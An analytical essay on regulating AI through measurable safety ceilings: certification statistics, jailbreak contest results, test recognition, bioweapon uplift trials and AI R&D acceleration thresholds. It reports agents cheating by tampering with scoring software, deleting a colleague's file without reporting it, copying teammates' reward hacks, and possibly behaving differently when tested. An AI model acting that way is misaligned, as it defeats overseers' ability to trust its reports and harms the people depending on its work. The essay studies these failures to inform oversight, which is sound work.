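The formula is practical for ordinary ceilings. A margin of one percentage point at 99 percent confidence takes about 23,000 samples. But a margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million samples per second. Counting failures directly would be far quicker. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 4.6 billion tests without a failure would support the same claim and would take 77 minutes at that speed.

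The method's reliance on the normal curve is a bigger worry. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which the method estimated how well language models coped with typing errors and came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That error is small, but it is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion. The scores also often failed the test for normality, and Levy and Perl accept that the method can't support a formal certificate when this happens.

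The units also differ, because the aviation ceiling is per hour and the test measures failures per image. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If a single misread image counted as a failure and errors were independent, the ceiling per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a real one.

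### Open-ended uses and hostile users

A certificate covers only the inputs that the authority listed. For a bank's customer service chatbot, the list might be 10,000 common questions and the ways people phrase them. Levy and Perl suggest that a monitor should detect any input outside the certified range and switch the system to a safe fallback. The bank's chatbot could pass unfamiliar questions to a member of staff. A general-purpose model that did this would be much less useful, because people use it for things that nobody listed in advance.

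An authority could instead define the range as a random sample of last month's real conversations. The certificate would then be close to a ceiling on the rate of harmful conversations. But the authority would again need the company's logs, and the sample would go out of date as people found new uses for the AI.

Levy and Perl's method treats failures as random accidents and expressly excludes deliberate attacks. Hostile users are harder to deal with than accidental hazards such as camera glare, because they learn from each failed attempt and share what works.

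A model's failure rate under attack depends heavily on who is attacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports on public contests in which people try to get models to break their rules. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. Only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each.

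In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 0.3 percent of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, someone making independent attempts would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. A skilled attacker would presumably need fewer.

The authority could keep part of the certificate if it changed what it certifies. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand experts with specified tools. A government could likewise require a model to withstand, say, 500 hours of work by skilled testers using any methods they choose. The certificate would then cover resistance to a certain amount of effort rather than a probability of failure, and it would lapse when someone published a better attack.

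### Training to the test

Companies can raise a test score by training the model on the questions, and China's standard suggests doing so. Its recommended safety measures include building a bank of test questions, using it to "optimize the model" and then testing again. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the score less informative, especially if the company also wrote the questions. 9to5Mac describes specialized agencies that help companies pass and compares their work to coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions exam.

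Coaching is useful if a model trained on 2,000 test questions learns to handle the whole subject safely, but the model may learn only to recognize those questions. A tester could find out which happened by writing new questions on the same subjects. If a model scored 97 percent on the old set and 88 percent on the new one, the second score would be the one to use.

Small changes in wording can also alter the result. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly rephrasing a harmful request without changing its meaning switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. China's pass mark allows a model to answer only 5 percent of forbidden questions, so whether it passes could depend on who wrote them. The tester could ask each question in ten different ways and count the model as failing that question if any of them works. This would better imitate a determined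 user, but far fewer models would refuse the required 95 percent.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but models that work as agents can sometimes look up the answers during the test. NIST, the US government's standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". It has found cases by reviewing transcripts but warns that it may have missed some.

### When a model recognizes a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.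 Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

An AI company could do the same thing deliberately. In the Chinese process that Bit Wise describes, the company sets up the accounts that officials use, so it knows which conversations are tests and could easily give those accounts a more cautious version of the model. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

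A language model might also behave differently during tests without anyone planning it. Test questions are often short and blunt and lack the clutter of real requests. A model trained on many of them could learn to be careful when a request looks like a test and less careful otherwise. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 had the reverse problem. They kept attacking because they mistook real systems for part of an exercise. In both cases, the test result depends on what situation the model believes it is in.

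After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added emissions tests on real roads. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is for officials to ask their test questions through ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those given to the official account. If a model refused 97 percent of 300 forbidden questions on the official account and 90 percent of another 300 on ordinary accounts, the difference would probably not be due to chance. China's rules require services to suspend users who keep entering illegal content, so the officials would have to spread their questions over many accounts.

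This would catch a company that treated official accounts differently, but not a model that recognized the test questions. Testers could address that by copying the style of real requests, including typing errors and irrelevant details, or by reusing real conversations with the names removed.

### What a common test makes comparable

Each Chinese company writes its own questions, so scores of 96 percent at one company and 97 percent at another don't show which model is safer. A common test would make the scores comparable.

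The industry consortium MLCommons released a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons published 12,000 prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 hidden for the official test. Models receive one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of replies break the rules, which means fewer than 12 replies to the hidden prompts. The other grades depend on how often a model breaks the rules compared with a reference based on small, openly available models. A grade of "good", for example, means between half and one and a half times as many rule-breaking replies as the reference.

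Grading a model against reference models is similar to comparing robotaxis with human drivers, except that nobody has decided that the reference models are safe enough. If MLCommons replaced them with better ones, a model could drop from "good" to "fair" without changing. A government that wanted a fixed ceiling would do better to use the 0.1 percent threshold. The first version of the test also used only single prompts, so it could miss harms that develop over a long conversation.

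Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, uses a common test to measure how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the software that scores them or doing something the task didn't permit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

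Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because every model faced the same 25 scenarios, differences in how people use the models can't explain this gap. Smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be above or below a 5 percent ceiling.

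The published rate is also an average over the scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 percent could mean that it cheats occasionally in all 25, or always in two and never in the other 23. The difference would matter a great deal to someone whose work resembled one of those two scenarios. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a regulator could set a ceiling on the worst result as well as on the average.

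Models can also do well on one safety test and poorly on another:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical misuse safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological misuse safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra, but its safeguards against biological misuse failed only about twice as often. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Combining these results into a single safety score would require weighting them, and the weights could determine which company ranked first.

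Even tests of similar behavior can give different figures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *最新安全评估报告*, an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng. Gray Swan's 0.8 percent doesn't show that OpenAI's models now cheat far less than they did, because the two tests used different tasks and definitions of cheating. UK AISI also treats its rates as lower bounds, since the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

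*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces the need for such monitors. It plants a known shortcut in each task, so that software can detect whether the agent took it. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but the count leaves out any cheating that doesn't use the planted shortcuts.

Whoever runs the common test gains considerable power. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to stop developers from training on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions are fair. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. If its scores had legal consequences, a government would probably want to inspect the questions and have a second body repeat some of the tests.

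No common test can standardize the setting in which people later use the model. Gray Swan tests agents on fixed tasks, while companies increasingly run them in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

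Most agents still copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so rejecting it didn't solve the problem. A model could therefore meet a 5 percent limit when tested alone but exceed it many times over in a team. The regulator would also have to test teams, and decide how large to make them and whether to include an agent that cheats.

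## A ceiling on how much a model helps people do harm

A government could set a ceiling on misuse uplift, which is how much access to an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A chatbot that answers a forbidden question fails a safety test, but the answer may not make anyone more dangerous, because it could be wrong or easy to find in a library. Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials, mostly about biological weapons, and the results range from no detectable effect to a fourfold improvement.

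### Points and multiples

Uplift can be measured as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or a ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₀ is the share of people who complete a task without the model and *p*₁ is the share who complete it with the model. If one model raises success from 1 percent to 3 percent, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 3. If another raises it from 40 percent to 60 percent, the difference is 20 points and the ratio is 1.5. A ceiling of "no more than double" would block the first model and allow the second, while a ceiling of ten points would do the reverse.

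The difference tracks harm more closely, since the first model adds 20 successes per 1,000 attempts and the second adds 200. But the ratio may carry over better from a trial to real attacks. Trials often supply the laboratory and the materials, so people in them probably succeed far more often than real attackers would. If one real attempt in 10,000 succeeded without the model, a tripling would mean two extra successes per 10,000 attempts, whereas two extra percentage points would mean 200. Nobody knows which figure would hold outside the trial. The ratio also becomes unstable when very few people succeed without the model, and it is undefined when nobody does.

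### What the trials found

In a typical trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups, which get the same task and the same amount of time. The control group can use the ordinary internet, and the other group also gets the model. Ideally, graders then score the results without knowing who had the model. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the model much more easily than they can attribute incidents or harmful conversations to it.

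Early trials found that AI models gave people little extra help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also describes a RAND exercise in which teams with and without AI wrote attack plans of similar quality. The RAND exercise had only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies.

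Results changed in 2025, when Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. People using a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42 percent, a ratio of 1.70 to the control group.

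Anthropic had decided in advance what these ratios would mean, so this is the nearest thing to an uplift ceiling in use. It considered the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, and significantly higher from a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Opus 4's ratio was so little below 2.8 that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it added them as a precaution. That was sensible, given the sample. Anthropic reports both scores as plus or minus 13 points. Even if we read this favorably, as only the spread among participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.

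The upper line, by contrast, was impossible for any model to reach in this trial. When a control group scores 25 percent, a perfect score in the other group gives a ratio of 4 and a difference of 75 points. That falls short of a ratio of 5, and of a raw uplift of 0.8 if that means 80 points. A ceiling written as a ratio therefore needs a task hard enough to keep the control group's score low.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the next and largest laboratory trial, which the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on basic laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Seventy-six could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries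 in search engines. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff mixed and coded the samples so that the scorers didn't know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. The trial found no uplift, but it didn't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

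Other results from the same trial slightly favor the AI group. Its members were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the control group. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

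A trial done on computers found that AI helped much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible.

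Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol, and graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than a control group of six, but nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked.

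### Why written plans and laboratory work disagree

The interval for the laboratory trial ends at 2.62, and the interval for the computer trial begins at 2.63. The two trials used models of about the same age, so the difference in results has to come from the tasks, the people or the scoring.

This is partly because laboratory work requires manual skill and other know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognizing unhealthy cells by their appearance. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

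But Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials in one task. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right things. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and concluded that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also show newer models giving more accurate advice. If that is right, the 2025 result probably understates how much the models of late 2026 would help, although nobody has published a laboratory trial of that size to confirm it.

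The size of the tacit knowledge barrier is disputed. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity experts rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. A small pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 offers some support for this view. All eight participants, with and without Claude, did surprisingly well at simple laboratory tasks (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). But more than 90 percent of the people in Active Site's trial failed to complete the harder sequence in eight weeks.

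Differences in scoring may explain as much of the gap as anything else. The written trials gave partial credit, while the main result of the laboratory trial was pass or fail. Everyone in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical error, so if Deloitte had marked the plans pass or fail on those errors, both groups would have scored zero and the uplift would have disappeared. Counting intermediate steps in the laboratory trial shows a modest benefit. A government setting a ceiling would have to choose between pass-or-fail scoring, which tracks harm more closely, and partial credit, which produces a signal earlier and with fewer people.

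Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for either. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in which seven of nine participants considered their task impossible without the model. The exercise had no comparison group working without the model, so it could not show whether they were right.

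### How many people a trial needs

Success at dangerous tasks is rare, and it takes many people to measure a small change in a rare event. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To tell a success rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent:

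*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

That is 860 people for one version of one model. Smaller effects take many more:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 3% | About 770 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Active Site's researchers planned for a large effect, assuming that 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Subject experts and skilled forecasters also expected a large effect, predicting 12 and 27 percent for the two groups. With the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

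The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost a manageable $10.7 million or so, and probably less because most of the costs are fixed.

Time is the bigger obstacle. Four people worked on Active Site's trial for more than a year, and the results came out six months after the last session. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. METR notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A government that required a laboratory trial before every release would in effect limit how often companies could release models, and it should say so openly if it wants that limit.

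METR's account, written by one of the trial's organizers, proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model. Several models could share one control group, and adding a model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. However, a dangerous model might be in use for months before a trial showed the danger. METR accepts this delay only for releases that a company can reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. Nobody can recall open weights, so open-weight models would need a trial before release.

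A rule would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. If it banned models with "statistically significant uplift", a developer could comply by running a tiny trial. With ten people in each group, a trial would miss a rise from 5 to 50 percent more than half the time. The rule should instead require the top of the confidence interval for uplift to be below the ceiling. Even for a fairly safe model, this would require a large trial. If the ceiling were five percentage points and a model's true uplift were two, from 5 to 7 percent, a developer would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the model complied.

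### Compared with what?

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on what the control group may use. Suppose that 10 percent of people complete some task with a new model:

| What the control group may use | Control group's success | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2023 | 2% | 8 | 5 |
| Today's internet, with AI blocked | 4% | 6 | 2.5 |
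| The best rival model | 9% | 1 | 1.1 |

(The rates are invented.) Developers have used all three baselines. Anthropic's 2025 article argues for the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to AI. The company's 2026 report on Mythos Preview defines uplift relative to the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker, though the control group in its trial had internet access. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available.

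Reflection wanted to know Beam's marginal risk, the danger its release would add to what already exists. There are good reasons to measure risk this way. A world without AI no longer exists, so it makes little sense to compare a new model with one. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K3, blocking Beam protects nobody, deprives researchers and businesses of a useful product, and punishes whichever company happened to come second.

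But the total risk can keep rising even if each release adds only a little. Suppose that 1 percent of people can complete a task today, and that each new model makes success 1.2 times as likely as the one before. After ten releases, the success rate is about 6 percent. Compared with the previous model, each release adds at most about one percentage point and multiplies the success rate by 1.2, so all ten would stay under a ceiling of two points or of 1.5 times. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 describes a similar danger in one of its other biology tests, where comparing each model with the last could have a "frog-boiling effect" that hides the crossing of an important threshold.

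Companies can also use each other as an excuse. If two equally capable models are on the market, removing either one would leave attackers with the same help, so each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, even though together they may have increased the danger a great deal. Defenders of marginal risk could fairly answer that this is a reason to regulate both companies at once, but that would require measuring the total risk from both models.

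Small margins are also extremely hard to measure. Telling 9 percent from 10 percent, as in the last row of the table, would take about 13,500 people in each group, and Reflection had ten in each. Two of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored above zero, compared with one of the ten using Beam, and the median in both groups was zero. At least eight Beam users would have had to score above zero for the difference from Kimi K3 to be statistically significant. The result, which Reflection acknowledges is not significant, is hardly evidence about marginal risk in either direction.

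*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and companies to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate base cases. For a legal ceiling, the best base case is probably a fixed one, such as the internet without AI, because the amount of help allowed then can't grow with each release. Comparing a model with others already available is more useful for deciding what to do when it exceeds the ceiling. If its rivals are below the ceiling, the regulator can hold that model back. If several hosted models already exceed it, the regulator should require better safeguards on all of them. If a model with open weights already exceeds it, acting against the others may achieve little.

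A fixed baseline will get harder to maintain. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and search engines now build it into their results. People who have used chatbots for years may also bring knowledge from them to the trial. Researchers can block AI on a participant's laptop, but they can't restore the web as it was in 2023 or undo what participants have already learned from chatbots.

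### How a trial's design moves the result

The easiest way to get a low uplift figure is to choose a task that is too hard or too easy. Both groups score about the same if almost everyone fails, as in Reflection's trial, or if almost everyone succeeds, as in Anthropic's 2024 pilot. The pass mark has a similar effect. After its trial had ended, Active Site lowered the requirement for one task to a fifth of its original level because the original was unrealistic given the materials supplied. Its researchers did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have favored either one. A regulator should require the same precaution and a pilot study to check the task's difficulty.

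The result also depends on who takes part. Novices have the most to learn, but they may not notice a model's mistakes or know what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices were holding the models back. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, even though everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. More training might have changed the result, and a real attacker could practice for as long as they liked. A developer that wanted a low figure would recruit people with little experience of chatbots.

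A trial's time limit can raise or lower the measured figure. Active Site's AI group was further along when the eight weeks ended, so a longer trial might have let that group complete more tasks, or given the control group time to catch up. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors (6.6) than people who had used the older Opus 4.5 (5.6). The newer model may not have been worse, because both groups had 16 hours of working time but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days instead of three. Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. If an extra day can affect the results more than a new version of the model does, a ceiling would have to specify the schedule exactly.

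The most important choice in designing a trial is whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic removed them for its trials, and Active Site's participants used models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These trials measure what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or defeated its protections. A trial of the public product would measure what most people can get. The results may not always differ much, since 89.6 percent of participants in the computer trial reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

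When a company hosts its own model, a regulator should ask for the figures with and without safeguards. The figure without safeguards shows how much depends on them. The ceiling should apply to the figure with safeguards, provided that the testers include people who are good at getting around them. For open weights, only the figure without safeguards is of much use, since users can remove the safeguards themselves.

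### Writing the ceiling

A workable rule might bar any publicly available model from raising the share of novices who complete a standard set of laboratory tasks by more than five percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet. A public body would measure this increase twice a year, and the top of the 95 percent confidence interval would have to be below the limit. A company whose model exceeded the limit would have a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

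Governments have the beginnings of a legal basis for this. The EU's code of practice already asks developers of the most capable models to estimate their risks with "state of the art" methods. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code doesn't define these methods and experts don't agree on them. A standard trial would fill part of that gap.

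Developers should not run the trials that decide whether they comply. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported any such trial as of July 2025. Anthropic now reserves the right to skip them for models that don't advance the frontier. Government AI institutes could run the trials, or hire an organization like Active Site and charge the companies. Active Site's trial offers a precedent, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for it and advised on it but had no authority over its design.

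Some of the tasks and results would have to stay secret, for the same reason as Gray Swan's test questions and also because attackers could learn from them. Active Site asked a board of biosecurity and national security experts to approve its paper before publication.

Putting every model through the same trial would make them comparable, as a common safety test does. At present, comparing results from different trials is nearly meaningless because the trials measure different things. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is based on scores for a written plan, while the 4.16 from the computer trial is based on accuracy on biology problems.

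The five-point limit in this rule is as arbitrary as Anthropic's 2.8, because nobody has established how uplift in a trial translates into attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' estimate that the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. That is an informed guess, and it suggests that most of the barriers to an attack lie outside the tasks in the trial. For example, Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain their own materials, equip a laboratory or hide what they were doing.

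A government could start with a ceiling based on novices, but it would also miss some of the most dangerous users. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers might already succeed often enough that the ratio would look small, even if the model saved them months of work. METR considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run, because experts are few and success at new research is hard to define.

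## Limits on a model's measured capability

An uplift trial takes months and a large group of volunteers, but a developer can test what a model does on its own within days or weeks. Companies and governments therefore often write their limits as capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards or a halt. Such thresholds are most attractive for harms that are very rare or haven't happened yet. Nobody can calculate how often AI systems help start pandemics, or how often they improve their successors faster than people can supervise, but testers can look for the abilities these events would require.

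A capability threshold is a proxy for a limit on harm, because it doesn't measure how often harmful events occur relative to exposure. Whether an ability leads to harm depends on who has the model, what they want to do with it and what defenses they face.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Several developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie them to safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. METR found capability thresholds in nine of 12 such frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They also collected the three leading companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research:

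| Company and version | Threshold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of automation | How fast progress would have been without AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for "several months" | What counts as a generation, and how many months |
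| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | How much faster, and than which period |

The thresholds for biological weapons are vaguer. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached this level but treated the model as if it had. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower biological threshold. It added that, on a literal reading of the upper threshold, "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons, and that it would probably revise the wording. A regulator could hardly fine a company for crossing a threshold if the company itself can't tell where that threshold is.

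In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's category for cyberattacks, for which it had never settled on a threshold. In April, it changed the baseline for measuring progress in AI research. Until then, it had compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. The new baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI.

The same evidence could meet a threshold based on past progress but fall well short of the one Anthropic now uses, which compares actual progress with progress without AI. METR estimated this autumn that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (summarized in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If AI caused 60 percent of the acceleration, progress without AI would have been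 1.4 times the old rate. The actual rate, twice the old one, would then be only about 1.4 times the rate without AI.

Outsiders can't check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose replacing the three companies' wording with one numerical threshold. A developer would cross it if its models improved at least five times faster than their earlier trend for at least three months.

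The figure of one extra year of progress comes from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which adds one year if kept up for a year ((2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year). OpenAI's is a fivefold rate, which adds the same amount if kept up for three months ((5 − 1) × 0.25 years = 1 year). Google DeepMind's threshold is worded loosely enough to fit either.

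The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark and add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy.

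The rate of progress is the gain in score divided by the time between two models. Anterola and colleagues applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and which scored 161 on the company's version of the index. Its immediate predecessor was only two months old, so they compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and was 134 days older:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

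For the baseline they used the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

This verdict depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index, found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and nearly all of the 357 days came after that. If improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by the same proportion, a baseline from the earlier period would be about 8.6 points a year, the ratio would be about 5.1, and Mythos Preview would have exceeded the limit. Anterola and colleagues are right to insist that the baseline period stay fixed, because a moving baseline would hide a steady acceleration.

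Errors in the scores matter less, but a three-point error in Mythos Preview's score would still move the ratio by about 0.5. Scores also depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power the tester lets it use.

A company could also get around the rule by delaying a release. If a new model scored 35 points above one released 134 days earlier, the ratio would be 5.8. Waiting another 23 days would bring the ratio below 5, though the company's own researchers could use the model the whole time. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they become available internally, which might require outside audits.

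Another weakness is that a company could make four years' worth of progress every year without ever crossing the threshold. A better rule might limit progress beyond the trend to one year's worth in any 12 months. A company would reach that limit after three months at five times the trend, four months at four times the trend, or a year at twice the trend. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained about 10 points more than the baseline predicts, or seven months' worth of progress, so it would have been more than halfway to the limit.

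Neither version shows whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress is a concern whatever its cause, because defenders have less time to prepare for each new model. That seems a good enough reason to require a review, but a government would probably need to know the cause before halting a company's research.

### What perplexity measures

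In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based on perplexity, a much older measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training models to predict text better, and that developers should use perplexity to track this.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that a text has three tokens to predict, and the model gives the ones that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean:

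(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which for this model is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

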